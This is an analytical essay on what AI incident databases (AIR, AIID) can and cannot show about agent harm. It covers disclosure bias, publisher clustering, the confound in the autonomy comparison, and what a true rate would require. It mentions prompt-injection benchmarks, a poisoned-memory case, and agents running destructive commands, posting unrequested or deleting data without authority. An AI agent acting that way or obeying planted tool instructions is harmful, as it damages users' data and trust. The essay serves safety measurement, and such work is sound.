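NASA allows one kind of numerical conclusion, a minimum. Pilots and others reported 29,434 cases of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude between 1987 and 1992, so at least that many occurred, "and probably many more". A minimum is often enough to show that a problem exists and needs attention. But it is only valid if the reports are correct, and the FAA notes that nobody investigates most of them. The FAA advises against using the data for distributions or trends but considers it very effective for finding hazards and the precursors of accidents.

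The same reasoning applies to AIR. If its labels are correct, at least 184 events or campaigns involving AI systems caused real harm and became public between 2022 and early September 2026, but the registry doesn't set an upper limit.

### What the 38% measures

Those 184 records make up 38% of the catalog. A reader could easily take this to mean that agent incidents cause harm 38% of the time, but the figure depends mostly on how the events became public:

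| Disclosure route | Records | Realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in use | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Vulnerability disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

No route has a share near 38%. The overall figure is an average of two very high shares and two very low ones, weighted by the number of records in each group.

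Suppose researchers had published twice as many vulnerabilities and demonstrations, with the same small shares of realized harm. The catalog would have 772 records, 189 of them with harm, and the overall share would fall to about 24%. If they had published none, the share would be 179 of 202, or 89%. The number of attacks in use and accidents would be the same in both cases, but the first change could be mistaken for a great improvement in safety and the second for a sharp decline.

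This also makes AIR's yearly shares useless for tracking safety over time, because the mix of the four routes changes from year to year. The last year is incomplete because the data stop in early September.

The high shares in the first two rows have a similar explanation. Companies seldom announce an accident that hurt nobody, so the accidents in a public database are mostly harmful ones. The 95% therefore doesn't mean that an agent's mistake nearly always causes harm. Among records in which a person acted on an AI system's output, 31 of 36 involve realized harm, compared with 124 of the 380 in which the agent acted. When a person reads bad advice and ignores it, there is usually nothing to publish, so this difference doesn't show that agents are safer when they act alone.

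### How much depends on a few publishers

Kumar and colleagues' main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involve realized harm. The 95% Wilson interval is 20% to 29%, but that calculation treats the records as independent draws.

The records are not separate in that sense. A researcher who demonstrates an attack on one coding assistant may try it on ten others and publish ten similar results, none with a victim. To allow for this, Kumar and colleagues grouped the records by the website that was their first source. They then drew whole groups at random, allowing repeats, and calculated the share of harm in each sample. Over 10,000 repetitions, the range was 15% to 38%.

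This range is about two and a half times as wide as the first. The width of such an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so the 336 records are about as informative as 50 independent ones. The equivalent number may be even lower, because records from different websites can come from the same research project or attack campaign.

Removing particular publishers has an even clearer effect on the share of records that involve realized harm. The largest publisher, an independent research site, accounts for 75 records, none of which involves realized harm. Without them, the share rises from 24% to 31%. The ten largest publishers together account for 170 records, of which 14 involve harm. Without all ten, the share is 40% (67 of 166 records).

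The 40% is no closer to a true rate than the 24%. Stories about victims are probably spread across many news sites and company blogs, while demonstrations come from a few productive researchers, so removing the largest publishers mainly removes demonstrations. The comparison does show how much the result depends on the habits of ten publishers.

Doubtful labels affect the share of records with harm less than one might expect. Among all records in which an agent acted, leaving out the 65 with a debatable causal role lowers that share only from 33% to 32%. Depending on how Kumar and colleagues settle all the debatable cases in the catalog, the share could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%.

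These intervals describe uncertainty about the kind of material AIR collects. They don't account for events that never became public, so a database could have very narrow intervals and still miss most accidents.

### The autonomy trap

AIR's result on autonomy is the most tempting one to over-interpret. Among the 336 records, the share with realized harm is 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems. These figures don't support requiring human approval for every agent, though such a requirement might be a good idea.

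The table below combines the attacks observed in use with the accidents, and the vulnerability disclosures with the research demonstrations.

| Autonomy | All records with harm | Attacks and accidents with harm | Disclosures and demonstrations with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval-gated copilot | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
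| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

The share of records with harm rises steadily in the second column but barely rises in the other two. Attacks and accidents usually involve harm at every level of autonomy, and disclosures and demonstrations almost never do. But attacks and accidents make up a larger share of the records at higher levels of autonomy, going from 8% for assistants and for approval-gated copilots to 31% for semi-autonomous systems and 56% for fully autonomous ones. The overall share with harm follows a similar pattern.

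An engineer would want to know how likely a failure is to cause harm at each level of autonomy. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, make this the middle term of a formula for risk:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure and the level of automation) × average severity of the harm

AIR's 54% is the chance of harm given that somebody published the event and a curator recorded it, which can be very different from that middle term. Suppose assistants and fully autonomous systems each fail 1,000 times, and 100 of the failures in each group cause harm, so the true chance of harm is 10% for both. A fifth of the harmful failures in each group become public, giving 20 records. Researchers study assistants intensively and publish 180 of their harmless failures, but only 18 from autonomous systems. The database would then show harm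 in 20 of 200 records for assistants (10%) and 20 of 38 for autonomous systems (53%). This would reproduce AIR's pattern almost exactly, even though autonomy had no effect on the chance of harm.

Researchers may well study assistants more, since big companies sell them to millions of customers and have programmes for receiving reports of weaknesses. A bot that posts in public without supervision is more likely to come to attention by embarrassing someone. Autonomy may also make harm more likely, and the mix of records may partly reflect this. The data can't separate the two explanations.

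Kumar and colleagues tried a standard adjustment on the full catalog. They took the share of harm for each autonomy level within each disclosure route, then calculated what the overall share would be if every level had the same mix of routes as the catalog. The adjusted shares were 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated copilots, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones. The gap between the lowest and highest autonomy levels shrank from 46 points in the main analysis to three.

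The adjusted figures are not evidence that autonomy is harmless either. The one for approval-gated copilots depends on three records of attacks and accidents. In the narrower set of 336, copilots have only two such records, one attack and one accident. The same adjustment also gives 41% there, but the figure would fall to 19% if a coder decided that the attack had caused no real harm. Kumar and colleagues rightly treat the adjustment as a check on the raw comparison and do not claim an effect in either direction.

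### Finding cases and checking tests

One record can be useful without any statistics. If an engineer is about to give an agent long-term memory, a single well-documented case of a poisoned memory is enough to show what to defend against. Failure rates and the database's bias towards publicized incidents matter little for this purpose, as long as the engineer doesn't assume that the database contains every kind of failure.

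The same logic can be used to check a set of tests. Kumar and colleagues compared the cases in the InjecAgent benchmark with AIR's fields. The 1,054 cases pair each of 17 tools that a user's agent might call with each of 62 attacks, so they are less varied than the total suggests. In every case, the attacker's instruction arrives in a tool's response.

To compare surfaces, Kumar and colleagues matched each tool to the kind of product that would use it. This gave 434 cases for enterprise assistants, 434 for browser agents and 186 for coding agents. AIR has 12 surfaces, so nine have no cases, including memory stores, plugins and multi-agent systems. The mapping involves some judgement. For example, InjecAgent runs its cases in a generic test program, which could count as an agent framework, another of the 12 surfaces. Kumar and colleagues didn't count it because it isn't equivalent to a product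 that people use.

More importantly, none of the cases resembles AIR's 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as destructive commands, unrequested posts and robots that lost control.

InjecAgent is designed to test how agents handle planted instructions, so it would be a mistake to treat a good score as evidence of general safety. Adding AgentDojo, another benchmark, would help only partly, because its 629 security cases are also constructed attacks. AgentHarm tests whether agents refuse harmful requests, not whether they cause damage during an innocent task.

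To cover the gap, test designers would have to vary the agent's working conditions without adding an attacker. They could give it a heavier workload, an unexpected empty table, more permissions than it needs or a backup that fails to restore. A designer might take one of the 92 records, recreate the conditions it describes and check whether the agent does damage.

The counts should not determine how many tests of each kind to write. Failures without an attacker make up 19% of AIR's records, but that share would fall if researchers published more vulnerabilities, even though the accidents would be just as important. A test designer can instead ask how bad each failure could be for the product being tested and whether the existing tests would catch it. A failure that is absent from AIR may still be worth testing for, since it might be one that outsiders can't see.

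### What a rate would require

Companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads must report collisions within ten days and declare their total autonomous miles each year, so collisions per mile can be calculated. Abraham and colleagues compared the state's monthly collision reports with the self-driving incidents in AIID. The correlation was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting the two series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

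Some of this mismatch probably arises because AIID also covers crashes outside California and cars with a human supervisor, while the state's reports cover only authorised tests on its roads. But anyone using the database to track changes in collisions would have learned very little.

Dividing incident counts by miles driven also changes the apparent trend. From December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly number of AIID incidents was roughly flat, while the number per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues attribute the number of incidents to growth in driving, not to worsening safety. That is plausible, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so a constant rate would fit the data too. Dividing by miles also doesn't correct for selective reporting. The incidents came mainly from news coverage, so the calculated rate would have fallen in the same way if journalists had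 lost interest.

An inaccurate denominator can also make a rate unreliable. NASA once surveyed pilots about their flying hours and the safety events they had experienced, which in principle is enough to calculate rates. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, some pilots reported implausible totals, as high as 400 to 600 hours in the recall period. If that period was the survey's usual 60 days, 600 hours would mean flying ten hours every day. Errors in the number of events were just as serious, because most of the events were rare. If three companies in a survey of a thousand had each lost one database to an agent, and one of them entered 30 by mistake, the total would rise from 3 to 32. The National Academies recommended against using the survey's public data to calculate rates or trends.

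For agents, a useful rate would need at least the following, all from the same set of deployments:

- the number of runs, for each product and version
- the permissions the agent had, such as read-only access or the power to change live data
- the level of human approval in force
- every event that met a fixed definition, including those that safeguards stopped and those that harmed nobody

The last item is the hardest. If an editor divided the number of AIR's records about a product by the number of times people had used it, the result would be the rate of *published* incidents, and a company that kept its incidents secret would look safer than it was. The numerator has to come from routine monitoring of the same runs that make up the denominator.

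How two agents compare also depends on the unit used for the rate. Suppose each causes ten unauthorised deletions in a million runs, but one takes five actions per run and the other takes 50. They are equally risky per run, but the first is ten times as risky per action. A customer choosing an agent for a particular job probably wants the rate per completed job, while an engineer designing a permission check may care more about the rate per action.

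Model providers already hold part of the denominator, because they charge for use. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments and recommend that insurers work with them to track customers' usage. Some of the report's contributors sell insurance, so they have a commercial interest in this data, but tracking usage is more manageable with so few providers. A provider can count requests to its model, but it often can't tell whether a customer's agent had write access to a live database or whether a deletion there hurt anyone.

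Even complete rates would not settle the question about autonomy, because companies choose which jobs to give to unsupervised agents. They may choose the easy ones or test those agents more thoroughly. Srivastava and Sah note that such testing could hide part of the effect of automation, while a larger volume of decisions could expose more unusual cases and exaggerate it. A company could avoid these differences by randomly assigning similar low-risk tasks to run with or without an approval step and recording the failures in both groups. This would take many runs, because even with no failures in 3,000 runs per group, the true failure rate in each could be as high as about one in a thousand at 95% confidence.

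A public database could start by asking every company that reports an incident how many times the same version of the agent ran with the same permissions in the month of the incident. Each answer would give only a rough figure for one product, and companies might decline to provide it. But the company can usually look up the number, which an editor can't reconstruct later from news articles.
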